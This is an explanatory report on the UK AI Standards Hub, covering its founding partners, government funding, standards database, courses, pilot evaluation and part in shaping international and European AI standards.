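# The UK AI Standards Hub

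## What is the AI Standards Hub, and who runs and pays for it?

The AI Standards Hub is a British partnership that helps people find, understand, use and influence technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, launched it in October 2022 with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) has since joined the partnership. The government provided the initial funding. The Hub has a website with searchable databases, runs training courses and events, and does some research.

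The AI Standards Hub tells people what standards development organisations (SDOs) are working on, trains them to take part and brings them together to discuss that work. It does not write standards itself. SDOs such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) do that. "We want the UK to lead the world in developing AI standards," said Chris Philp, then the technology minister, in the UK government's press release of 12 January 2022, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The Hub can serve that ambition only indirectly, by sending more and better-prepared people into the committees where SDOs make decisions.

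### Standards, certification and accreditation

A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, methods or definitions. It may define a term, explain how to measure a property of a system, or list the procedures a company should have in place. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. On its page about the partnership, *AI Standards Hub*, NPL says it expects standards to matter more for AI governance as the range of applications grows.

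Countries take part in ISO through a national standards body, which in the UK is BSI. Experts from the member countries sit on a committee, where they write a draft and revise it until they broadly agree. The national bodies then open the draft to public comment and pass the replies to the committee, which revises the text. Finally, the member countries vote. Outsiders can take part mainly by joining the national committee that shadows the work or by commenting on the draft while it is open. Both options take time and require knowing that the draft exists.

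A company may want proof that it complies with a published standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its use of AI. A certification body can audit the company against that standard and certify in writing that it meets the requirements. Accreditation is a check that the certification body is itself competent and impartial. The British government has appointed UKAS to carry out these checks, and UKAS assesses bodies that certify management systems against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1.

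BSI certifies companies as well as representing the UK in ISO. In January 2026 it became the first certification body to hold UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). This means that BSI audits companies and UKAS audits BSI. UKAS says this gives confidence that organisations are managing the risks of AI effectively. The certification assesses how an organisation runs itself and doesn't test whether a particular model is accurate or safe.

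### From strategy to launch

The government first announced the hub in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, a ten-year plan, according to techUK's *New hub launched to test AI standards*. The press release of January 2022 named the Turing as leader of a pilot, supported by BSI and NPL. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Office for AI, a government unit for AI policy, backed the pilot. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which many later accounts name as the Hub's sponsor, did not yet exist. The government expected the Hub to improve the governance of AI and help attract investment and jobs to the UK, which had recently left the European Union.

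Before building the hub, the partners held six roundtables to learn what people needed from it and which topics it should cover. Each was with a different group: established companies developing AI, large companies buying it, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts who already worked with standards development organisations. The partners also surveyed more than 300 people. According to a blog post the Hub published at its launch, most of those consulted had very little experience of standardisation, and every group rated the importance of standards above the amount of thought it had given them. The partners took this as a clear sign of need. It is decent evidence that people already interested in the subject lacked knowledge of it, but weaker evidence of wider demand, because the survey went to "interested individuals" and the partners asking the questions were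 also designing the hub.

The Hub launched on 12 October 2022, according to the Bayes Centre's *Partner News*. Of the 1,024 people who attended, 108 were there in person and the rest joined online. A new administration had taken office in early September, and Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* counted the Hub among the first initiatives that administration publicly supported. DCMS and the Office for AI still backed the Hub.

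In January 2022 officials used the word "pilot" for the whole venture, and Computer Weekly wrote as though a trial had already taken place that month. The actual pilot ran for six months after the launch, from October 2022 to March 2023, according to *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), a review that DSIT commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Information Labs. From the start, the Hub organised its work under four "pillars": an observatory that tracks standards and policies, community and collaboration, knowledge and training, and research and analysis.

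### Who does what

During the pilot, the Turing was lead partner and the point of contact between government and the other two organisations. It also contributed its research on AI and its effects on society. BSI contributed its knowledge of how standards are made and its seat in the international standards bodies. NPL contributed its expertise in metrology, the science of measurement, which includes working out how uncertain a result is. If two laboratories test the same AI system and report different error rates, a metrologist would check whether the difference is real or falls within the uncertainty of the tests. In its January 2022 statement, NPL promised to use this expertise to give people confidence in the technology and data underlying AI.

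The government had a larger role than the word "supporter" suggests. According to Taylor and colleagues, DSIT led the creation of the Hub, gave it strategic direction, tied its work to government policy, promoted it to ministers and helped it make contacts abroad. The partners sent the department six monitoring reports in six months. DSIT nevertheless told the evaluators that it valued the Hub's "independence from government", which it thought had helped the Hub's reputation at home and abroad. That independence can mean little more than that experts, rather than officials, ran the activities and wrote the research, because the government chose the partners, supplied the money and helped to set the priorities.

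The partners benefited too, and credited the department's involvement with helping outsiders to see the Hub as legitimate and commercially neutral. BSI sells copies of standards and certifies companies against them, so a hub that encourages firms to adopt standards could look like marketing for one of its own partners. At the launch, BSI's director-general of standards, Scott Steedman, said that BSI would champion ISO/IEC 42001 as a British Standard. This doesn't show that BSI steered users towards its products, and Taylor and colleagues report no complaint that it did, but BSI's commercial interest helps to explain why the partners wanted the government to stay.

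The evaluators judged the collaboration a success, despite some administrative problems. One partner found the reporting forms too generic in some places and too detailed in others. Two partners had to submit estimated instead of actual spending because the deadlines were so short. Taylor and colleagues suggested that DSIT deal with all the partners directly on monitoring, instead of going through the Turing alone. The Hub's complex legal structure also slowed the signing of agreements with outside organisations. One interviewee asked for more structured oversight of the Hub's decisions.

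### Money

The government provided about £1.3 million in seed funding for the pilot. Taylor and colleagues attribute this funding to DSIT, although DCMS was the responsible department when the Hub opened. The partners also contributed substantial work and resources rather than cash.

The partners' main complaint about the funding was that it was too short-term. They said they could not set long-term goals or plan properly with a six-month horizon and no certainty about what would follow. The size of the grant seems to have been less of a problem, at least in the short run, since DSIT asked the partners to deal with the risk of underspending. An organisation can easily have both problems, because it is hard to hire people or commit to long projects with money that may stop in the spring.

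DSIT and the partners disagreed about the remedy. DSIT wanted the partners to take full ownership of the Hub and find a variety of funders. It argued that this would make the Hub more legitimate by giving more kinds of organisation a stake in it, and would relieve public budgets in a difficult economy. The partners were interested in DSIT continuing to contribute.

The department's argument about legitimacy has some merit, but it depends heavily on who the new funders are. Money from large AI companies would broaden the Hub's funding base but could weaken its reputation for neutrality. Charging users is a problem because the small companies and civil society groups the Hub set out to reach, which rarely take part in standards work, are likely to be the least able to pay. Taylor and colleagues also warned that a revenue stream built around users might oblige the Hub to change its strategy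 to suit them. They advised the partners and DSIT to spend the next six months planning for the following two or three years, possibly with a professional fundraiser. They thought the department should either prepare an orderly exit or become a formal partner and pay part of the cost.

The Hub continued after its pilot ended. On its About page, it credits the government with supporting it through DSIT, but doesn't give a sum or say whether the support is cash. It also doesn't say there whether the partners ever took the full ownership that DSIT had in mind. The Hub has found more collaborators. It organised its March 2026 Global Summit in Glasgow with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN human rights office and three other organisations, but this is weak evidence about who pays for the Hub's staff and website during the rest of the year.

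### Changes of people and partners

UKAS is the one clear addition to the partnership. When Taylor and colleagues wrote in July 2023, "Hub Partners" still meant the Turing, BSI and NPL. In March 2026, Suzi Daley of UKAS joined speakers from those three on stage in Glasgow for the welcome from the Hub's partners, according to the Hub's summit page. UKAS must have joined the partnership between those dates. The Hub's About page doesn't narrow this down. It describes UKAS as one of the organisations behind the Hub, but its sentence defining the partnership still names only three.

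Adding UKAS, the national accreditation body, makes sense. In 2022 Sundeep Bhandari of NPL praised the Hub for uniting some key parts of the country's "National Quality Infrastructure", the institutions that handle standards, measurement and the checking of compliance. Accreditation was the obvious gap. The addition does mean that one Hub partner, UKAS, assesses another, BSI, as part of its ordinary business.

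For several years, Florian Ostmann was the person most closely associated with the Hub. His UN Global Compact speaker biography, *Florian Ostmann*, lists him as Director of AI Governance and Regulatory Innovation at the Turing, where he led the institute's work on the Hub. By the time of the Glasgow summit, he had moved to the London School of Economics as a policy fellow. Ana Alania had also left the Turing. According to her OECD profile, *Ana Alania*, she had spent two years there "driving the work" of the Hub, and by March 2026 she was managing AI programmes at NPL, one of the Hub's partners.

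It is less clear who took over. The AI Standards Hub's staff biographies say that Arcangelo Leone De Castris, a research manager at the Turing, supports the Hub's development alongside his work for BridgeAI, a programme that helps businesses adopt AI. Christopher Nathan, a policy fellow, spoke for the Turing at the opening in Glasgow. Neither man's biography calls him head of the Hub. There has been more continuity at the other founders, NPL and BSI. Bhandari spoke for NPL at the launch in 2022 and again in 2026, and the summit's list of speakers describes Sahar Danesh of BSI as a "founding partner".

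These moves do not show that the Turing gave up the lead. Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), a project listing for that year's AI Action Summit, still described the institute as acting "on behalf of" the Hub. NPL called itself only a founding partner when it announced its new centre for AI measurement shortly before the Glasgow summit.

The Turing has since changed direction. Critics had attacked it for some years, and some wanted it closed. The government, its main funder, demanded a new course, and George Williamson, who had run a government unit that builds equipment for the intelligence agencies, took charge in 2026. In *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, Stan (2026) reports him saying that the institute would now focus mainly on "national resilience", from protecting critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states. In November a midterm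 review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The priorities Stan describes do not include standards, and Williamson's reported remarks leave the Hub's place unclear. It could fit the new programme, since resilience arguably needs agreed ways of testing AI, or a smaller institute could leave such work to BSI and NPL.

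The Hub's sponsor in government changed abruptly in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that had led the government's engagement on digital technical standards. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, science and innovation to an enlarged business department, and telecoms, media and the Government Digital Service to DCMS, which had backed the Hub in 2022 (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The Cabinet Office did not mention the Hub in setting out these changes. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged AI policy the most fragmented area after the reshuffle and quoted a consultant who expected to get no work done with government before the autumn. Ball also reported that the business department took on AI adoption and emerging technologies, which would make it a plausible home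 for the Hub.

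## What does the Hub offer, and how well has it worked for its users?

New leaders are also taking over the Hub's website. The Turing's public policy programme was still running it in December 2024, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Accessibility Statement*. In a front-page notice in late 2026, the Hub said that NPL and BSI would lead the next phase and that the Turing was stepping back from its leadership role to work on national resilience. It also said that the site was in transition and would "reopen soon". The partners gave no reopening date and did not say whether the databases, courses and user accounts would come back in the same form.

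### The standards database

People the partners consulted before the launch complained that they did not know which AI standards existed or which applied to their sector or problem. In response, the Hub built its main tool, a searchable database of standards.

According to the AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to the AI Standards Database*, the database covered 15 international standards development organisations (SDOs). It concentrated on those that produce the most work on AI, including ISO, IEC, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). It included both draft and published standards, as well as "AI-enabling" standards on subjects such as data or IT governance that matter for AI but aren't unique to it.

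Users could search for standards by keyword or filter them with drop-down menus. One menu filtered by topic, such as bias, explainability or privacy, and another by stage of development (pre-draft, draft or published). Others covered the application (robotics, for example), the sector, the issuing body and the type of standard, such as one that defines terms or one that sets out a test method. Users could also choose to see only standards open for public comment, or only those free to read.

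Each entry named the issuing body and its committee, gave the standard's stage of development and usually a summary, and linked to the SDO's website if the standard was published. The Hub only catalogued standards, and the SDOs sold or gave away the texts. An entry also showed whether a published standard was under revision and whether it had a special legal status, such as "harmonised" in the EU or "designated" in the UK. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the EU law the standard covers, and a designated standard works in much the same way in the UK.

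People with an account could follow a standard and get notified when it opened for comment or moved from draft to publication. They could also tell other users that they had worked on a standard, used it or wanted to contribute to it. AI Standards Hub's *Four interactive features* suggests using this information to find and message people with similar interests.

### From search to comment

For example, a company that wanted guidance on governing its use of AI in November 2022 could have filtered the AI Standards Hub for drafts that apply to every sector and found the entry for *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the standard for AI management systems. It would have learned that the standard was for organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems, that the text had reached the draft stage on 9 November, and that the responsible committee was ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which writes international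 AI standards for ISO and IEC jointly.

The company would have found the next step in the discussion forum at the foot of the entry, where a user called Jon had posted a last call for comments by 2 January 2023 and directed readers to BSI's Standards Development website. It would have needed a second account there, which was free, to read the draft and comment. It had less than eight weeks, including Christmas, from the start of the draft stage. The forum also had information that a newcomer would have had trouble finding elsewhere. Another user, Tim, later wrote that the UK comment period had closed that week, but that anyone who contacted him in the next couple of days could still send in the forms.

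BSI's site has the same basic layout for newer projects. The page for *BS ISO/IEC 42007*, a project on how to design certification and other schemes for checking AI systems, has the scope, the name of BSI's AI committee (ART/1), a link to read the draft and a comment form. BSI also lets people follow a standard and emails them a weekly digest. Someone interested only in standards that pass through BSI could therefore manage without the Hub's alerts. The Hub was more useful to people who didn't yet know which SDO was working on their problem.

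ISO and IEC published the standard on 18 December 2023, and from then on the company could buy the text and work towards certification. The Hub last updated its entry in July 2024. BSI now has a page for a later version, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* ("EN" marks a European standard), which a company could not have learned about from the Hub's entry. A catalogue like this goes out of date quickly unless somebody has time to maintain it.

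### The other libraries, and a larger rival

The Hub kept two smaller libraries alongside the standards database. One held policy documents, including government strategies, laws and roadmaps for future standards, and the other research publications. Users could follow items in both. The Hub also planned to link individual standards to related laws and regulatory requirements, which would have helped companies that turn to standards because of a legal duty.

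ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* is now a bigger catalogue than the Hub's, giving access to more than 870 AI standards and related technical publications, compared with "300+" standards on a later version of the Hub's homepage. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because ITU counts technical reports as well as standards. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, ITU set up the exchange in partnership with the IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the Hub. For a British user who only wants to search, the Hub's own database is now less necessary than it was in 2022. Its remaining advantages are the route to BSI's consultations and the information on legal status in the UK.

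### Training

The Hub's online courses were free to anyone with an account, and most were for beginners. BSI produced the Hub's *Introduction to standards*, which takes about an hour and explains what standards are for and how they help businesses and governments. The Hub's *Introduction to AI assurance*, also an hour long, came from the Turing and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system or its developer meets stated criteria, and the course covers who does this and what it looks like in practice. According to OECD's *Introduction to AI assurance*, the course has quizzes and interactive diagrams and is intended for people ranging from AI developers to regulators.

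NPL contributed courses closer to its own field. One introduces trustworthy AI, including the role of independent organisations in checking it. Another, announced in NPL's *New course available*, teaches risk management to people whose organisations use AI in-house or are considering it, and requires no prior knowledge of AI or risk management. An hour of this can teach a newcomer how the system works but is unlikely to prepare anyone to argue over a clause in a committee. The Hub also offered some live training that went further, including sessions on the key concepts of explainable AI and on quantifying uncertainty in measurements.

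Two users reported on the page for the AI Standards Hub's *Introduction to trustworthy AI* that the course was closed to learners. Staff told one of them that people with a Turing email address could not log in because the institute had already registered them on a separate system, and suggested using a different address. Two complaints are too few to show how common the problem was. NPL also offers the course on its own training site, which should help while the Hub's website is in transition.

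### Events, newsletter and forums

The Hub's webinars mostly explained what the SDOs were doing, for instance on explainable AI or on European standards for the EU's AI Act. Its workshops were more participatory. During the pilot, the Hub held one on automated transport, one for certification bodies on ISO/IEC 42001, and others on particular draft standards, as well as a separate forum for regulators. Later it brought together trade unions, civil society groups, officials and academics from the UK and the EU for two workshops on AI in recruitment and employment. Its newsletter covered these events, along with new reports, webinar recordings and blog posts by the partners' staff.

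The routine programme seems to have shrunk by 2026. The AI Standards Hub's *Events* page listed no upcoming events, although its past events included the Glasgow summit, a UK Digital Standards Summit and a consultation session on a draft ETSI standard for securing AI.

The online forums seem less active than the events. The Hub gave every standard its own discussion thread, and a listing of the forums consists largely of the same automatic opening post inviting people to share their thoughts. One copy of the Hub's *Standards Database*, with entries updated in January 2025, shows no replies or followers for any standard displayed, but these zeros aren't reliable because the copy has an unusual web address and may be a test version whose counters never worked. Still, it would be unsurprising if few people wanted to discuss a standard in its own thread. The thread on ISO/IEC 42001 was useful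 because it had a deadline and someone offering help.

### How many people used it?

Nearly all the usage figures come from the pilot, and Taylor and colleagues collected them in their 2023 evaluation.

| Pilot phase, October 2022 to March 2023 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Standards in the database | 346 |
| Database searches | over 6,000 |
| Clicks through to draft standards on BSI's site | 793 |
| Policy documents | 98 |
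| Research publications | 71 |
| E-learning modules | 7 |
| Website visitors | 15,100 |
| User accounts | 869 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 1,030 |
| Events | 13 |
| Live attendees at those events | 801 |

These numbers are respectable for six months of work on a dry subject. The 793 clicks are the most interesting, because people were going from the Hub to where they could influence a draft. The Hub had recommended that its users comment on four standards. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many clicks led to a comment, or whether any comment changed a draft.

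The evaluators list 13 events (three webinars, six workshops, three sessions for regulators and the launch) with a total attendance of 801, but the launch alone drew 1,024 people. Presumably the Turing, which supplied the total, left out the launch or counted attendance differently. Either way, a typical event had about 60 or 70 people.

The Hub does not appear to have published newer totals for accounts, searches or attendance at its routine events, so it is hard to tell whether use rose or fell after March 2023. The "300+" standards on its later homepage suggest that the database had not grown much since the pilot.

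### What the 2023 evaluation found

Taylor and colleagues had four main sources. DSIT surveyed the Hub's users between 15 February and 15 March 2023 and received 29 responses, equal to 3.34% of the accounts. It also interviewed 16 users. The evaluators sent a questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners, and read the partners' monitoring reports and material from focus groups that the Turing had run. They used these sources to assess the Hub's effects in five areas, from awareness of standards to influence on policy, and the running of the pilot in three more.

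Most survey respondents said their understanding of technical standards was limited or partial before they found the Hub, so it was reaching at least some of the newcomers it wanted to reach. Of the 28 people who rated whether its resources met their expectations, 61% gave a positive score and 14% a negative one. Of the 25 who answered a question on standards development, 68% agreed that the Hub was helping the UK AI community to influence and engage in it, and 12% disagreed. The Hub scored best on collaboration, with 82.4% calling it a good place to work with others and share knowledge. Respondents also ranked community and collaboration first among the Hub's four pillars, though those from the private sector were most interested in training.

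The interviews help explain the scores. Interviewees called the world of standards "impenetrable" and "excessively political", and one complained that SDOs give newcomers no introduction beyond "very boring documents". They liked being able to sort the database, see how far along a standard was, and meet specialists at events. Some also welcomed the effort to involve small companies and academics instead of "just Big Tech".

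Users also asked for content tailored to sectors such as healthcare and transport, practical guidance on applying standards, and material that non-specialists could follow. Some wanted advance notice of events and help understanding individual SDOs' procedures. The partners had themselves noticed that interest was concentrated around London, few civil society groups took part, and discussions rarely led to joint projects. The workshops on recruitment and NPL's course on risk management meet some of these requests, although neither replaces step-by-step guidance for, say, a hospital buying a diagnostic system.

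### How far to trust the results

The percentages come from very few people. The 68% is 17 people out of 25. If those 25 had been a random sample of the Hub's users, the 95% confidence interval would be about 48% to 83%. Taylor and colleagues do not say how many people answered the question about collaboration, but with at most 29 respondents, 82.4% must be 14 out of 17. The same calculation gives an interval of about 59% to 94%.

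The sample was also self-selected. People who had tried the Hub once and lost interest had little reason to respond, so the results are probably more positive than the average user's opinion.

The scoring was also generous. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 10, and the evaluators counted 6 to 10 as positive, 5 as neutral and 1 to 4 as negative. They called everyone in the positive group "promoters". In the Net Promoter Score, a widely known customer survey method, only people who give a 9 or 10 are promoters. A 6 is closer to indifference, and without the individual scores readers can't tell how many of the 17 were enthusiastic.

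Asking users whether the Hub helps "the UK AI community" is also difficult because they can report whether it helped them, but have little way of knowing what it did for everyone else. Most interviewees recognised this when discussing the adoption of standards, and said they could not judge the Hub's impact.

Another problem is that DSIT both paid for the pilot and asked users what they thought of it. The survey was anonymous, but 11 of the 16 interviewees let the department use their names. Anyone who hoped to work with DSIT, or wanted the Hub to survive, had a reason to answer favourably. The answers may still have been true, and the evaluators did publish criticisms, but a survey run by the consultants would have been more convincing.

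Taylor and colleagues were open about much of this. They warned readers to treat the percentages with caution, since a few answers could change them substantially, and acknowledged that disengaged users were less likely to respond. They used the interviews to gather ideas, without claiming statistical validity. Their evidence on how the pilot was run came mostly from the partners' accounts of themselves. They also decided in advance to count any step towards the Hub's long-term goals as positive, which was reasonable because six months was too short to achieve them. Their final verdict of "extremely successful" therefore means that the Hub had made a promising start.

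The evaluation combined several sources to make up for the weaknesses of each. This helps, because the search and click counts don't depend on anyone's opinion and they support what users said about the database. But the method works best when the sources have different biases, and nearly all the evidence here came from the Hub's funder, its partners or its more engaged users. The evaluation is good evidence that a group of interested people found the Hub useful and could say why, but it can't show how typical they were or whether many of them went on to take part in writing standards.

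The partners wanted to measure that last point, for example as a percentage increase in UK participation. Taylor and colleagues recommended setting targets, with the pilot's results as a baseline, and checking regularly with users. No later evaluation of the Hub seems to have appeared. *Shaping tomorrow*, DSIT's digital standards strategy of June 2026, named the Hub as one of the initiatives that would help people overcome barriers to taking part in standards work. The government also promised in the strategy to monitor British participation and to report publicly each year on the strategy's progress, but DSIT ceased to exist before the first report was due.

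## How does the Hub try to influence international AI standards?

The AI Standards Hub aims to help people follow international standardisation and to inform its direction. It has no vote on the committees that write the standards, so it runs workshops on drafts, does research and brings standard-setters together.

### The route through BSI

The formal route is through BSI's AI committee, ART/1, which agrees the British position. According to BSI, ART/1 feeds British views into SC 42 and JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards for CEN and CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies, not EU agencies, and BSI remained a member after the UK left the EU.

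In undated slides, BSI counted 37 participating countries and 22 observers on SC 42, with 30 projects under way. Each participating country has one vote, so the British vote will rarely decide anything by itself. Experts can have more influence before a vote, when they propose a project, edit a draft or persuade other delegations. BSI noted that British experts had already won approval for some of the new standards they proposed.

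The Hub is linked to these committees mostly through individuals. Adam Leon Smith, who helped run one of its first workshops, is deputy chair of the national AI committee, and Valerie Livina of NPL takes part in AI committees at BSI, CEN and ISO. Some of the people Taylor and colleagues consulted suggested giving the Hub its own "institutional presence" in the SDOs. BSI, which runs the committee that the Hub's users want to influence, is now taking over the Hub's leadership with NPL. This should at least make it easier to pass comments on.

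### A workshop on transparency and explainability

In January 2023 the Hub tried to get newcomers' views into two early SC 42 drafts. One, ISO/IEC 12792, was a taxonomy of information people might need about an AI system. The other, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covered ways of explaining why a system behaves as it does.

The Hub held a webinar in December 2022 at which experts working on the drafts explained them. The five-hour workshop followed on 11 January at the Turing. The organisers sent out reading in advance and required no experience of standards, according to AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI* (2023). Twenty-one people came from companies, government, regulators, civil society and universities, according to AI Standards Hub's *Event review*. Smith and Lauriane Aufrant, who were helping to develop the standards, guided the discussion.

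The participants spent most of their time on definitions, which can have practical consequences. For example, if a contract requires a "transparent" system, the definition of transparency helps determine what the supplier has to disclose. In the AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability*, the group proposed defining transparency as the availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" about relevant aspects of the system. A supplier could not meet that definition by publishing thousands of pages of raw logs. One of the group's two definitions of explainability required a system to give the correct reasons for its own behaviour in time for people to scrutinise them.

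The Hub then posted the definitions on its forum and invited comments until 1 February. One user argued that a model is interpretable only if a specialist in the subject can fairly easily predict its output. Smith promised to represent that view in the working group, though he suspected that the experts there would disagree. Another user suggested replacing "faithful" with "truthful", or perhaps using both, and Smith changed the word and added a note about the debate. The Hub planned to send the final version to the SC 42 working group responsible for both drafts.

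The definitions in the finished specification on explainability, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025, do not use the participants' wording. The specification defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. Transparency means that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders", with none of the workshop's five adjectives. The committee took the definition of transparency from its 2022 vocabulary standard, replacing "made available" with "communicated".

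The workshop may still have had some effect. Committees like to reuse terms they have already defined, and the experts could have used the discussion elsewhere in a long document. But the remaining similarities do not show that it did. Both definitions of explainability refer to the reasons for a system's behaviour, but the participants were amending a draft that may already have done so. Settling this would require the working group's record of which comments it accepted.

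### How a British code became a European standard

The UK has had a clearer success with ETSI EN 304 223, a standard on the security of AI systems. It deals with threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read. ETSI (2026) describes 13 principles covering a system's life from design to retirement. The standard applies to systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI.

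The text began as a voluntary code of practice that DSIT wrote with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), building on guidelines that the NCSC had written with its American counterpart. DSIT asked for views on a draft in summer 2024. In its response, the government said it had added "data custodians", the people responsible for a system's data, to the groups the code addressed, and had tied the principles more closely to risks specific to AI. DSIT also commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, to write an implementation guide, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025).

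When ministers published the code on 31 January 2025, they announced that it would go to ETSI's committee on securing AI as the basis of a global standard (UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*). Unlike ISO, ETSI lets companies, universities and governments join directly, so DSIT could take its text there without first asking ART/1 to persuade SC 42 or JTC 21.

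| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Asked for views on a draft code | DSIT |
| January 2025 | Published the code and guide | DSIT, with the NCSC |
| April 2025 | Issued a technical specification, TS 104 223 | ETSI |
| November 2025 | Held a consultation session on the draft European standard | The Hub, with DSIT and BSI |
| December 2025 | Completed approval and released EN 304 223 | National standards bodies and ETSI |

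ETSI finished its 15-page specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), less than three months after the code came out. To turn a specification into a European standard, ETSI consults the national standards organisations and asks them to vote. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, the DSIT official Issy Hall explains that the UK organisation was BSI.

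The Hub became involved at this stage, holding a 90-minute online session on 6 November 2025. Hall introduced the draft and Sahar Danesh of BSI moderated. The organisers limited places and expected everyone to have read the documents. They planned to use questions and live polls to gather opinions on the definitions, whether organisations could carry out the requirements, and what was missing, according to AI Standards Hub's *ETSI EN 304 223 (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (2025). Hall says the session helped people comment on the draft and that a range of industry participants attended. She doesn't say how many attended or whether any comment changed the text.

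Most of the credit belongs to DSIT and the NCSC, which supplied the text, and to ETSI, whose members developed it into a standard. The specification came out almost seven months before the Hub's session, and approval was due the month after the session, so there was probably little room for major changes. The session may have been more useful for preparing companies to apply the standard and for showing DSIT where those companies would need guidance. Participants in a workshop at the Hub's Glasgow summit discussed the same problem for critical national infrastructure.

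Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that national standards bodies approved the European standard. The standard had grown out of the UK government's own code, which the government had promised to revise to match. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* still described that revision as coming "soon".

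### Standards for the EU's AI Act

EN 304 223 is a European standard, but it cannot be a harmonised standard under the AI Act until the EU cites it for that law. The same applies to ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency standard from the Hub's workshop, which the European bodies adopted unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025.

JTC 21 is writing the standards intended for the AI Act. In March 2026 the work was "entering the finishing stretch", according to the programme for the Hub's second summit. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs JTC 21, was due to speak there about what should come next. He planned to argue that standard-setters were broadening their focus from risk to quality, including how well a system performs. This could help buyers compare products, but it would require meaningful measures for many different uses.

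British companies that sell AI in the EU have a strong interest in these standards. The Hub seems mainly to have explained them. It held a webinar on JTC 21 during the pilot, published blog posts on the role of standards in the AI Act, and invited people involved in drafting the standards to its summits. Those invited included Tatjana Evas, the lead lawyer representing the EU's AI Office in JTC 21, and James Gealy, who co-leads the European standard on AI risk management. The Hub does not appear to have run a workshop on a JTC 21 draft like the one it held on transparency.

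### Research and foundation models

The Hub's research is harder to assess than its events. Taylor and colleagues count two reports from the pilot on "strategic questions around AI", but give no titles, methods or findings. The partners told them that the research had produced new insights that would shape decisions about AI governance, but readers can't check this without the findings. The evaluators advised the partners to start measuring the results of their research.

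Later in 2023, the Alan Turing Institute planned a report on priorities for international cooperation in AI standards. It was to draw on a workshop at a UN-backed meeting on internet policy, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards* (2023). The organisers also hoped that countries starting similar programmes would find new ways to work together.

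The Hub has worked on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt for many tasks, mostly through events. It devoted the whole second day of its 2025 London summit to these models. Marta Ziosi of the University of Oxford opened with recent research on gaps in the standards for large language models, which generate text, and on how international standards bodies could address those gaps. Other speakers discussed openly available models and how to measure the environmental impact of training and running foundation models.

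One difficulty is that standards take a long time to write. SC 42 took more than two and a half years to get its explainability specification from an early draft to publication, while companies release new models every few months. Another difficulty is that SDOs have competition. One London panel brought together the IEEE, the UK's AI Security Institute, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building the most advanced models. They discussed which of these kinds of organisation should work out good practice, and whether their answers would converge. In 2026 the leading AI companies planned a standards body of their own, which also suggests that some of this work may happen outside the SDOs.

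### The summits in London and Glasgow

The Hub tries to bring standard-setters together most visibly through its summits. It held the first in London on 17 and 18 March 2025 with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with more than 100 member organisations. The first day covered regulation, human rights, global participation and assurance. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025), the speakers included a British minister, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, the heads of the IEC and ETSI, and the deputy heads of ISO and the ITU. Speakers from China, Japan and South Korea also took part.

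For the second summit, in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026, the Hub kept these partners and added two British ones, The Data Lab and Responsible AI UK. The programme was more practical, with sessions on assurance, healthcare, autonomous vehicles and infrastructure. The SDOs mostly sent less senior people, and AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026) lists no British minister, though a Scottish government official gave a keynote. This fits the summit's theme of putting standards into practice, but it may also mean the event had less political weight.

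The organisers confused two international agreements in the Glasgow programme. In December 2025, participants at an AI standards summit in Seoul adopted the Seoul Statement on Artificial Intelligence, a commitment to develop safe, inclusive and effective international AI standards. The Seoul Declaration is a separate document that leaders adopted at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments about AI safety, in May 2024. One session description referred to the Statement correctly, but the description of a session on human rights dated "the Seoul statement" to the May 2024 summit and then discussed the "Seoul Declaration".

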